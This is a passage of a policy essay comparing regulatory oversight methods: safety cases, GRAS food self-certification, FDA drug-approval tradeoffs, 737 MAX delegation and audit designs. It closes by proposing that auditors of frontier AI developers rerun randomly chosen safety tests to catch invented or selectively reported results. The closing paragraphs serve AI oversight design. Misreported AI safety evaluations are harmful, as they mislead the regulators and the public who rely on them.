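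She also objected that supporters had little evidence that safety cases reduced accidents. She contrasted safety cases with SUBSAFE, the programme that the US Navy set up after losing the submarine *Thresher* in 1963. SUBSAFE requires physical or documentary proof that critical parts meet their specifications, with frequent audits, and the Navy has not lost a submarine certified under it. That record is good but doesn't settle the argument, because submarines also improved in other ways and the Navy has far more control over its contractors than most regulators have over companies.

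Supporters of safety cases had already admitted much of this. Tim Kelly of the University of York, who helped to develop the modern form, listed common failures in *Are Safety Cases Working?* (2008), including documents that were written to excuse a finished design or that nobody used after approval. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, replied to the wider criticism in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015), arguing that a company following a detailed standard also relies on an unwritten argument that compliance makes the product safe. A reviewer can challenge a written argument, and can reduce confirmation bias by looking for evidence against it.

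Rushby's reply works only if the reviewer actually challenges the argument. A regulator could combine the two positions by requiring a company to include the ways its system might fail and the evidence against its own conclusion, then giving the document to someone who gains nothing from approving it. Neither position gives much reason to trust a safety case that the regulator receives only on request, as under the 2026 SELF DRIVE Act.

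### Food ingredients that nobody has to report

Since 1958, American law has required Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval for a new food additive unless qualified experts generally recognise it as safe for its intended use, an exemption known as GRAS. A company may decide for itself that its ingredient qualifies and start selling it without a filing or any other notice to the FDA. Congress wrote the exemption with familiar ingredients such as vinegar and pepper in mind, but companies also use it for new ones.

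A company can voluntarily send the FDA a notice describing its evidence that an ingredient is safe. The FDA may reply that it has no questions, which is not formal approval. If the FDA raises doubts, the company may ask it to stop evaluating the notice, and can still sell the ingredient if it remains convinced that the ingredient is safe. Careless companies can therefore avoid the review that careful ones go through, either by not filing a notice or by ending the evaluation early.

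*Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food Determined to Be Generally Recognized as Safe* (2013), by Thomas Neltner and colleagues, examined 451 of these notices, all from companies that chose to show their safety assessments to the FDA. An employee of the manufacturer made 22 per cent of the assessments, and an employee of a consulting firm chosen by the manufacturer made 13 per cent. Expert panels chosen by the manufacturer or its consultant made the remaining 64 per cent, so none came from an independent panel.

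Ingredients without a notice are much harder to study. In 2014 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, identified 275 chemicals from 56 companies that appeared to be on sale based on undisclosed safety decisions. Neither that figure nor the conflicts of interest shows how many ingredients are harmful. A company scientist can judge an ingredient's safety correctly, and most of these substances may well be safe. But the Government Accountability Office pointed out in 2010 that the FDA could not ensure the safety of decisions it did not know about, and recommended that companies at least tell it which substances they had judged safe.

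Tara flour shows what can go wrong without an independent check. In 2022 hundreds of Americans fell ill after eating a lentil product that contained the flour, a protein made from the seeds of a South American tree, and the FDA counted 133 people who went to hospital. The FDA did not announce until 2024 that it had found too little evidence to regard tara flour as generally recognised as safe. It did not prove that the flour caused the illnesses, but an earlier reviewer would only have had to notice that evidence of safety was missing.

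A federal court upheld the voluntary notification system in 2021. In March 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the FDA to explore ending companies' option not to notify it, and the government later added a rule on compulsory notices to its regulatory agenda. Until such a rule takes effect, companies may still decide in private that an ingredient is safe. Compulsory notices would give the FDA a list of the ingredients people are eating, but would not by themselves let it keep an ingredient off the market while it still had doubts.

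### What approval costs

A reviewer who delays a good product can also cause deaths, and the victims are hard to identify because they never had the product. The best measurements come from medicines, which the FDA must approve before sale. Under a 1992 law, drug companies began paying a fee for each application, and the FDA used the money to hire reviewers and meet deadlines. The Government Accountability Office found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

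*Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), by Tomas Philipson and colleagues, estimates that earlier access to drugs was worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. It estimates that drugs the FDA approved during the period and later withdrew for safety reasons cost at most 56,000 years. The benefit estimate deserves some caution because it is converted from economic benefits rather than based on a count of patients who survived. But even its lower end is more than twice the highest estimate of the harm.

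This is an argument against slow review more than against review itself, since the FDA became faster by hiring people. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. Reviewers in a hurry may accept evidence they would otherwise question.

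More testing can also be worth the wait. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (2020), Matthew Grennan and Robert Town compared European and American regulation of coronary stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open. Stents reached European patients earlier because Europe required less evidence. They estimated that the American requirements were close to the best balance between access and information, and that European patients would have gained from more testing before sale. The right amount of review seems to vary between products, so an estimate for stents doesn't show how long to test a robotaxi.

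The available estimates for driverless cars come from models. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a research institute, found that allowing the cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver saved more lives in nearly all their scenarios than waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. In some scenarios, the difference reached hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades. The result depends on whether the regulator can tell that a car is 10 per cent safer. If it approves cars that are less safe than human drivers, allowing them early leads to more deaths.

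Reviewers also approve products they should have refused. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The original trials were too small and too short to measure that risk well, so the drug still needed monitoring after its launch.

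A shortage of experts can make an agency depend on the industry it regulates. Boeing's 737 MAX went through full government certification, but the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work on its behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down. A House committee concluded in 2020 that the agency had delegated too much and that Boeing had withheld crucial information. It is hard to say how much the agency relied on Boeing because of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry's interests, and how much because Boeing had the people who understood the software.

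Europe's chemicals agency has a milder version of the same problem. Its 2026 report on REACH lists the growing workload of its scientific committees as a limitation, along with poor data and late updates, according to SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026). Charging the industry for review can pay for more staff. Critics worry that an agency funded by company fees will come to favor the companies. That risk is probably smaller when a company cannot choose its reviewer or negotiate the fee. For example, a drug company pays the FDA a fixed fee whatever the outcome, and cannot take its application to a more lenient agency.

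### Choosing between audits and approval

Random audits, targeted audits and full approval need different things from the authority.

| | Random audit | Targeted audit | Full prior approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | A complete list of filers | Clues to which filings are bad, such as complaints or crashes | Enough evidence to judge a product before wide use |
| Staff | Enough to check a sample | Enough to follow up the clues | Enough to judge every application without long delays |
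| Legal power | A penalty large enough to outweigh the low chance of an audit | Access to records and the power to stop harm quickly | The power to refuse |
| Main weakness | The product may already have hurt someone | Filers who raise no suspicion escape | Delay, and harm from wrong refusals |

A random audit is the cheapest way to find out how common a problem is. A sample of 400 filings gives a margin of error of about five percentage points, whether there are 5,000 filings in total or 50,000. In Gujarat, 566 repeat readings at plants under the old rules were enough to expose widespread false reporting, although the researchers did not choose all of those plants at random. A targeted audit will usually find more faults for the same effort, but the authority then cannot tell how bad the other filings are, as ECHA's early results showed. An authority can do both by choosing most cases on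 suspicion and the rest at random.

Random audits first require a complete list of what could be audited, and no such list exists for American food ingredients. Europe has one for chemicals, but the penalties are too weak for the audits to deter much. Texas has a list of driverless vehicles and could audit their operators' evidence if the legislature gave it the power to see that evidence.

Checking only a sample of companies makes little sense in frontier AI, where there are only a few developers and one bad model could do enormous damage. An assessor could instead visit every developer and randomly choose which of its published safety tests to rerun. The developer would have to supply the same model, prompts and tools it originally used, and would not know in advance which tests would be chosen. This would catch invented or selectively reported results at a modest cost. It would not reveal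 dangers the developer never tested for, so someone would still have to look for missing tests.
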